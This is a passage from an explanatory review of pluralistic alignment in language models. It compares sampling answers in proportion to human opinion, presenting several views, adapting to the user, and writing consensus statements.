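Such training is rare. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) notes that many papers measure the mismatch but few try to correct it. Modular Pluralism, an earlier attempt, combines the outputs of models that each imitate a community, and depends on those imitations being accurate. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) generates personas and their perspectives when it receives a question. On two datasets and four open models, it reduced the divergence from human opinion by 8.4% to 26.4% compared with Modular Pluralism. The distributions came from first-token probabilities at a temperature of 0.1, so the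 scores might differ at another setting.

### Showing several views or adapting to the user

Sampling is only one way to respond to disagreement. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* defines three aims that Taylor Sorensen and co-authors distinguished in 2024. *Distributional* pluralism reproduces the frequencies of people's answers, as proportional sampling does. *Overton* pluralism presents a range of views people support, and *steerable* pluralism follows a perspective someone specifies.

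An Overton answer to the 60–40 question would explain both A and B. Every user then sees their own view alongside the other, no answer depends on a random draw, and users gain little by asking again. The developer has to decide which views to include, but can judge them on their merits instead of their frequency. It can leave out a dangerous view and include a well-supported one, even if only 1% of people hold each. It must still decide how much space to give each view, which is a milder form of the proportionality problem.

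If the user wants to know how opinion divides, the model can also state the percentages. The measurements support this over sampling, because the percentages that models stated matched populations more closely than their output probabilities did. However, the stated percentages made opinion look more evenly divided than it was.

Adapting to the user, as the group-aware version of NLHF does, depends on knowing what that user wants. If the model correctly identifies a user's side with probability $a$, a fraction $a$ of users get the answer they prefer. For a 60–40 split, this beats proportional sampling once $a$ exceeds 0.52 and beats always giving the majority's answer once $a$ exceeds 0.6. The model doesn't need to guess when a user states a preference. Halpern and colleagues point out that personalization can narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe, and some researchers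 want to limit it for that reason. This risk might matter a lot for a question about immigration, though it hardly matters for one about which colour to paint a room.

Halpern and colleagues also mention distilling several answers into a consensus statement. This can produce a response that wasn't among the original options, which no lottery over those options can do. It works only if people have enough in common, and a statement vague enough for everyone to accept may not answer the question.

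A user who wants one name for a character, for example, doesn't want a survey of opinions about names, and may have no view for the model to adapt to. Halpern and colleagues see particular value in sampling for creative work, where models otherwise keep returning to the same few responses. Sampling poses little risk to the user in these cases, since they can always ask for another response.
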